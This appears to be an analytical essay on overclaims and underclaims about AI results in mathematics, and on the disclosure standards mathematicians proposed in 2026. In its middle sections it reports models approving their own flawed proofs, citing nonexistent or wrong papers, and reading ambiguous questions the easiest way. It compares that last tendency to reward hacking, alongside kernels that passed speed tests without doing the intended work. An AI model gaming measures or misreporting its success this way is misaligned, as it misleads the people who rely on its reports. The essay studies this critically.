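In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses. The BBC reported that the system had taken two days to reach a conclusion about drug-resistant bacteria that had taken José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London about a decade. They had studied why certain pieces of DNA turn up in many species of bacteria. They concluded that the DNA travels in particles that pick up tails from different viruses, and that the tails determine which bacteria the particles can enter. The team hadn't published this finding, so the AI couldn't simply have looked it up.

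However, New Scientist reported some weeks later that the team had published a paper in 2023 on how this DNA uses viral tails to spread, and that the system had been given that paper. Penadés told the magazine that the pieces of the answer had already been published and the AI had put them together.

The system did make a useful connection, and its hypothesis matched a result that only the team knew. But people had chosen the question and discovered most of the facts it connected, so the story overstated the AI's share. The comparison of times was also unfair, because the decade included laboratory work to test the hypothesis, while the AI only had to propose it.

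### Who benefits from an overclaim

All of these cases could have arisen without anyone lying. Few people can judge a research result, and a social media post reaches everyone else before those few have read the paper. Feng and colleagues add that AI's supporters have "obvious incentives to exaggerate" what it can do in mathematics. This admission is more credible because their own employer is one of the companies with that incentive.

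They also describe a stranger incentive for mathematicians to overstate AI's part in their own work. Researchers usually want more credit for themselves, but a decent theorem that would get little attention as the work of two mathematicians may get a great deal if it is credited to AI. On the DeepMind scale, this would push authors to report a C when the AI's contribution deserves only an H. A grader therefore can't assume that authors who give the AI most of the credit are just being modest.

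Competition between companies encourages haste, but it also produces critics. Hassabis and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, both mocked OpenAI's Erdős claim almost immediately. Rivals are most useful when a claim is easy to check, as OpenAI's was once Bloom had explained what his website meant by "open". The A-Lab's claim took specialists much longer to check because they had to go through the X-ray data compound by compound. Ben Savitzky, a physicist at the Berkeley laboratory, told Dairaghi that "the push to do things faster is what's causing a lot of errors".

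### The model's own overclaims

The first overclaim is often in the model's answer, before anyone has announced a result. Aletheia's internal checker had approved all 200 of the Erdős answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong, but Feng and colleagues found 137 of them fundamentally flawed. Someone who posted one of these answers without checking it would have had about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

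Researchers have suggested two possible reasons why a model misses errors in its own proof. Training may reward it for guessing or bluffing when it doesn't have the answer. Alternatively, the long chain of reasoning that leads to a wrong answer may act as false evidence for it. They didn't establish which explanation is right.

Giving a model access to the internet made its false citations harder to spot. Without search, one model based a proof about knots on a theorem from a 2013 paper that didn't exist, and it listed authors, a journal and page numbers for it. After Google trained the model to use search, it made up papers like this much less often, but it still cited a real 1976 paper for a "classical result" that isn't in it. A reader who only checks that the paper exists would miss this error.

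Aletheia also tended to interpret ambiguous questions in whichever way made them easiest to answer, even when an expert would see at once that nobody had meant that. This happened in First Proof too, where one version of Aletheia misinterpreted the fifth question and the other answered it correctly. Feng and colleagues compare this tendency to reward hacking, in which an AI satisfies the measure of success without doing what people wanted. Sakana's kernels similarly passed a speed test without doing what was wanted. In both cases, the system can report success, and a person who trusts the report will unknowingly make a false claim.

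### What happens when a system can give up

Aletheia can return "No solution found" instead of an answer. This makes the answers it does give more reliable without solving any extra problems. The last column below counts every unanswered problem as a failure:

| Test | Problems answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | 29 of 30 | 96% | 93% |
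| PhD-level exercises | Under 60% | Over 82% | About half |
| First Proof, first version | 6 of 10 | 67% | 40% |
| First Proof, second version | 6 of 10 | 83% | 50% |
| Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 31.5% | 9% |

The Olympiad figures are average marks for proofs. The Erdős row counts any mathematically valid answer, including answers to the wrong question. The 31.5 percent figure in that row excludes 12 answers that were too ambiguous to mark.

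On First Proof, five of the second version's six answers were right. If it had also given wrong answers to the four questions it left blank, only half would have been right. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would happily accept fewer answers in exchange for greater accuracy, because checking answers takes up their time.

But giving up only helps if the system can detect its own failures. Aletheia gave no solution for 70 percent of the Erdős problems it tried, and most of the solutions it did give were wrong. That run used an older and substantially weaker model than the First Proof runs, so the runs differed in more than the problems.

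### Underclaims

After the Erdős episode, Bloom still called GPT-5's ability to search the literature "useful and impressive enough" without exaggeration. By February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly by finding old papers, according to Scientific American. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann proof, told the magazine it was a mistake to say that AI was "just a search engine". It had once or twice pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

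Part of the A-Lab's claim also survived. Leeman and colleagues had concluded that the vast majority of the products were wrongly identified. When the A-Lab team reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of 40 identifications, and outside reviewers assessed this work. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success. The critics were asking whether the lab had made something new, while the A-Lab team checked whether it had made its intended compounds. The lab did much better on the second question, and a robot that can reliably make a chosen compound is useful even if the compound isn't new.

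Despite the February scandal, Sakana's system showed that AI could write faster kernels. The average speedup was still 1.49 times after Lange, Sun and colleagues removed the flawed tasks, and on their own stricter test, some kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

Other underclaims were true when made but went out of date. In January 2026 Tao estimated that only 1 or 2 percent of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the AI of the time to solve with minimal human help. By the end of October, a quarter of the 68 much harder problems on Bloom's list had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's model. In February, Scientific American wrote that language models had yet to produce a proof that "would create buzz if it came from a human". OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture came three months later. In the same article, Daniel Litt said that parts of the internet had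 "vastly overhyped" every individual result so far. He was probably right, but those results were a poor guide to what would happen by the summer.

These statements described the models of the time, and they become underclaims when somebody repeats them without the date. They are also likely to last longer than overclaims, because companies delete posts about false breakthroughs out of embarrassment, while people rarely have to retract a remark that AI can't do something.

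Dairaghi's article, published in April 2026, ends with a materials consultant saying of AI tools, "They're not going to replace people." According to an editor's note, the interviews date from 2024 and don't necessarily reflect the field in 2026. Without the note, a reader would naturally take a two-year-old opinion for a current one.

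## What should a claim disclose?

Many overclaims would have been harmless if the announcement had included one more fact. Kevin Weil's post about ten Erdős problems, for example, left out that GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers. During 2026, mathematicians began listing the facts they expect anyone announcing an AI result to disclose.

### The Advisory Group's recommendations

On September 21, 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that a new internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company gave no details of the solutions, so mathematicians working on a well-known problem had to wonder whether the model had already solved it.

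The same day, nine senior researchers launched the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Tim Gowers and Ravi Vakil are among the members. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, but they agreed with the company to form an independent group instead. The members are unpaid, according to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

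AGMAI surveyed mathematicians about how OpenAI should release its results and received over 600 replies in eight days, a good response. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on September 29. A "clear plurality" of respondents supported them, but a plurality can be less than half, and people with strong opinions were probably the most likely to reply.

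The group began by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The rest of its advice is for companies that do this anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the usual customs apply: post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks. If nobody understands the paper yet, the company should do the following when it releases the result:

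1. Search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. Rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper.
2. Deposit the paper promptly in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with a permanent identifier and a record of later changes.
3. Publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of its chain of thought, the time it took and the estimated cost of the computing.
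4. Formalize the proof as far as possible, including a challenge file for Comparator, the strict Lean checking program. If this would take too long, state clearly what remains unformalized.
5. Explain how AI came to be used on the problem. For a mass release, also explain how the company chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the models failed to solve.

The company should then help pay for the work of understanding the results, and existing nonprofit institutions should decide who gets the money. The group also wants fairer access to powerful models. According to a summary by the mathematician Capucci (2026), it believes companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access.

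The words "of comparable difficulty" matter because a model that solves 90 of 100 easy problems and none of 100 hard ones has an overall success rate of 45 percent, which describes neither group. But the recommendations have a gap because they don't explicitly cover how many times the model tried each problem it solved, or which ideas came from people. Full prompts would show some of this, but not whether someone discarded failed attempts.

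### What Leiden and Harvard add

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which an international group of researchers published in June 2026, focuses more on mathematicians' own conduct. The London Mathematical Society's summary, which has the same title, lists some of its advice to individual researchers, such as disclosing their use of AI tools and taking responsibility for the correctness of their results. The declaration also warns that models often fail to cite the human work they draw on.

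Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports another concern, that AI proofs can contain subtle errors, which extra scrutiny could help to catch. In Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics*, the researcher Rodrigo Ochigame says that disclosing tool use might be the easiest recommendation to carry out.

Citing sources may not be enough to preserve human credit. In the blog post *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman points out that mathematicians cite the results they use but not everything those results depend on. As AI proofs build on other AI proofs, the original human work will drop out of the citations, and profbachman doesn't see how the declaration itself would prevent this. The objection is fair where credit is concerned, but a reader can still learn a lot about whether a particular proof is new from its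 immediate sources.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) presents the conclusions of thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry, who met at Harvard for two days in October. It describes a possible model for authorship in larger groups, in which a paper could specify who did the investigation, analysis, validation and writing, as in laboratory science. If the roles aren't clear, the authors should collectively understand the paper in detail and answer for its claims, even if they used Lean or an AI checker.

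Under the Harvard standard, a proof that nobody understands seems to have no possible author. AGMAI would let a company release such a proof if the company supports the work of explaining it. AGMAI's approach seems better for a proof that Lean has checked, because other people can use a true theorem before anyone can explain why it is true. If a proof has not been formally checked, somebody needs to read it before others build on it.

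Citation practices could also conflict. AGMAI calls for an AI's paper to credit whoever introduced each idea. Harvard CMSA recommends that later papers using a result cite the reference that will help readers most, which may be someone else's clearer explanation. Both practices can work together if the clearer explanation identifies where the ideas came from.

### Eight questions to ask

These standards, together with the interaction cards that Feng and colleagues proposed for recording human help, can be reduced to eight questions:

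1. What exactly does the result state? "Solves Erdős problem 741" is not enough, because the answer depends on the meaning of "density".
2. Who or what checked it? If the answer is Lean, has an expert confirmed that the code states the right theorem?
3. Where did anyone look for an earlier solution, and what is the closest one they found?
4. How many problems did the AI attempt, and who chose them?
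5. How many tries did it get at each problem, and what did all the tries cost, including the failures?
6. Can readers see the prompts and the original outputs?
7. What did people contribute, including hints, repairs and choices between answers?
8. Who will correct or withdraw the result if it is wrong?

A company can leave most of these questions unanswered and still have a true theorem. A missing cost estimate, for example, doesn't cast doubt on a theorem if Lean has checked a proof of the right statement. But readers need answers to questions 4 and 5 to work out how often the system succeeds, and without answers to questions 6 and 7 they have to take the company's word for an A for autonomy. None of the answers would show how significant the result is.

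### How OpenAI's October release does

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts one week after AGMAI's recommendations, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had drawn on them. The table compares the release with the eight questions:

| Question | What OpenAI disclosed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | The full manuscripts | On October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals |
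| Checking | Complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the results by October 10 | The other manuscripts were at different stages of checking |
| Literature search | Citations in the papers | OpenAI promised better citations in future releases |
| Problems attempted | About 4,000 | The total doesn't show how hard the failures were |
| Tries and cost | An average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | The average leaves out failed problems |
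| Prompts and outputs | Prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results | No prompts for the rest |
| Human contributions | A person edited one manuscript for readability | Two results didn't follow the standard procedure |
| Responsibility for errors | A public log of withdrawals, with earlier versions kept | No named human authors |

This is far better than the September announcement, which gave a number but no proofs. The 4,000 figure is especially valuable, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check because it comes from OpenAI's private records.

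The missing prompts are harder to excuse. If nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt, as OpenAI says, the prompts are probably short and similar, and the company could easily publish them all. The phrase "a single prompt" also leaves open whether OpenAI ran that prompt once or twenty times before it got a proof. The ten reasoning summaries are of limited help here. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling them "reasoning traces" because they are compressed accounts of the model's attempts, not the original reasoning.

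An average can also hide large differences between results. If 370 of the 372 groups of results had taken two hours each and the other two had taken 188 hours each, the average would still be three hours. These numbers are invented, but in *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) identifies two real exceptions, the zero-free strip for the zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects. Leech and colleagues infer that the zeta result took far more than three hours of computing.

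The zeta result is well supported because its formal statement uses the standard definition of the zeta function and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check. There is much less public evidence about how the model found the proof or whether people helped, so a reader who is confident that the theorem is true can still reasonably doubt the A in its A3 grade.

OpenAI handled mistakes fairly well. It gave its reasons for withdrawing the three faulty manuscripts and kept the old versions, which lets readers see what changed. Each manuscript has its own citation details. But the papers are in OpenAI's collection on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and AGMAI had asked for a repository that no AI company controls. OpenAI said it was still looking at alternatives run by the mathematical community.

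OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs over time. On October 10, 42 percent of the 372 groups of results had them, or about 156 groups. Kevin Buzzard later examined Lean code for about 290 theorems. If he was counting groups, the number had nearly doubled. He may have counted manuscripts instead, in which case it had changed little, since 42 percent of the 722 manuscripts is 303. A dated list of the theorems with Lean code would have shown whether more had been added.

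Outsiders have filled in some of the gaps. *OpenAI Math Collection*, a catalogue of 103 of the groups, puts a badge on each one that has Lean code. The badge is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the code states the paper's main theorem.

### Did OpenAI ignore the main request?

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) objected to the release the next day. AHM (2026) argued that OpenAI had ignored the central point of AGMAI's advice, not to test advanced problems on internal models. It called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

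AHM is right about the testing. OpenAI wrote on October 6 that it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics so it could develop better tools for scientists. OpenAI had announced over 100 solutions eight days before AGMAI made its request, so some of the testing came before the request, but the company clearly intended to continue.

The objection applies much more strongly to producing the results in private than to publishing them. AGMAI also asked companies that already have significant results to release them responsibly and as soon as possible. Withholding the 722 manuscripts would have left mathematicians working on problems that OpenAI believed it had solved.

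### Secrecy and safety

A company can reasonably worry that complete records of a model's reasoning would help competitors copy it, so AGMAI accepts a summary of the chain of thought. The answers to most of the other questions reveal very little to competitors about how the model works, for example how many attempts failed, what a literature search found or who repaired a lemma. If the prompts are sensitive, an independent evaluator could read them in confidence and report whether they contained any mathematical hints.

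Access to the model is more difficult. AGMAI warns that private models could create a "two-tier system" in which companies advance faster than everyone else. OpenAI said in October that it was working to release its model responsibly. But in November, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be released safely. If they are right, equal access would help mathematicians but put other people at risk.

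The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). He proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. He thinks this would help people learn to make AI safer. It would also give mathematicians access, but not necessarily first, because the company could work through a list of open problems before releasing the model.

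Supervised access is a reasonable compromise. Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. Such access lets someone outside the company measure what a model can do before its release, though it doesn't let ordinary mathematicians use the model for their own research.

### Reviewers' time and delay

Experts don't have time to referee every proof. At First Proof's rate of two or three referees per solution, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about 1,400 to 2,200 reports. Requiring experts to approve every proof before release would therefore delay useful results for years.

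AGMAI doesn't propose that rule. Its recommendations assign most of the work to the companies, which can use their own models to search the literature and make the papers readable. A clear statement with a valid Lean proof also saves experts from checking every line. Harvard CMSA recommends giving mathematicians credit for turning verified AI proofs of significant results into readable mathematics, which might make more of them willing to do it.

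Most of the disclosures shouldn't cause much delay either. A company that has kept proper records already has its prompts, costs and list of attempted problems when the run ends. Formalizing a proof can take much longer, so AGMAI allows a company to publish first and state what Lean hasn't checked. A few days spent looking for an older solution is a small delay for a problem that has been open for decades.

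### Who would enforce any of this?

Martin Hairer, a member of AGMAI, admits in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) that companies can ignore the group and will probably use its statements for publicity. A reader named Jerome Buzzi commented that if companies had cared about scholarly standards, they could easily have hired academics to teach them. Hairer responds to this kind of doubt by arguing that mathematicians can't refuse to explain how to do better and then complain about bad behavior.

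The October release gives each of them some support. Within a week, OpenAI had adopted several recommendations that required little sacrifice, such as publishing the number of problems attempted. It declined to stop testing its private model, which would have required much more.

Journals can require disclosure from their authors, but not from a company that posts proofs on its own website. An independent repository would have more influence if mathematicians came to expect results there, because it could refuse papers that lack the required information. Prize committees could demand a full account of the human contributions before paying. Journalists could ask the eight questions before calling something a breakthrough.

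### Registration, evaluation or disclosure?

Voluntary disclosure is only one way to make claims more reliable. A company could also register its problems before it starts, or let an independent group run the test. Each would catch different faults:

| Fault | Registration in advance | Independent evaluation | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported failures | Yes, unless the company tried the problems privately first | Yes | Only if the company counts honestly |
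| Hidden retries or hints | No | Yes | Only if the company reports them |
| Raising a problem's importance after solving it | Yes, if somebody grades it beforehand | Yes, if the evaluator fixes the grades beforehand | No |
| A wrong proof | No | Yes, if the checking is good | Often, once outsiders can read or run it |
| An older solution | No | Sometimes | Sometimes, if readers recognize the result |

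If OpenAI had published its list of 4,000 problems before the run, nobody would now have to trust the company about the total, and outsiders could see how hard the failures were. To hide the list from competitors, it could have published only a digital fingerprint at first, a short code calculated from the file. Once the list came out, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that the list hadn't changed.

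Registration still has a large loophole. A company could try 4,000 problems in private, then register 400 of them, including the 372 it had solved. Its official success rate would be 93 percent. An independent evaluator can prevent this by choosing the problems and running the model, as First Proof's organizers did with their second set of questions, but they needed thirty referees for ten questions. Independent evaluation is the best way to measure a model's ability on a sample of problems, but it takes far too much work to check every result a company announces this way.

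Disclosure covers everything else, including results that already exist and models that outsiders can't use. It works best for claims that readers can test. Because OpenAI published its manuscripts and Lean code, readers were able to find errors, and Buzzard found mismatched theorems. But they couldn't tell from those files whether the model had really attempted 4,000 problems rather than 8,000.
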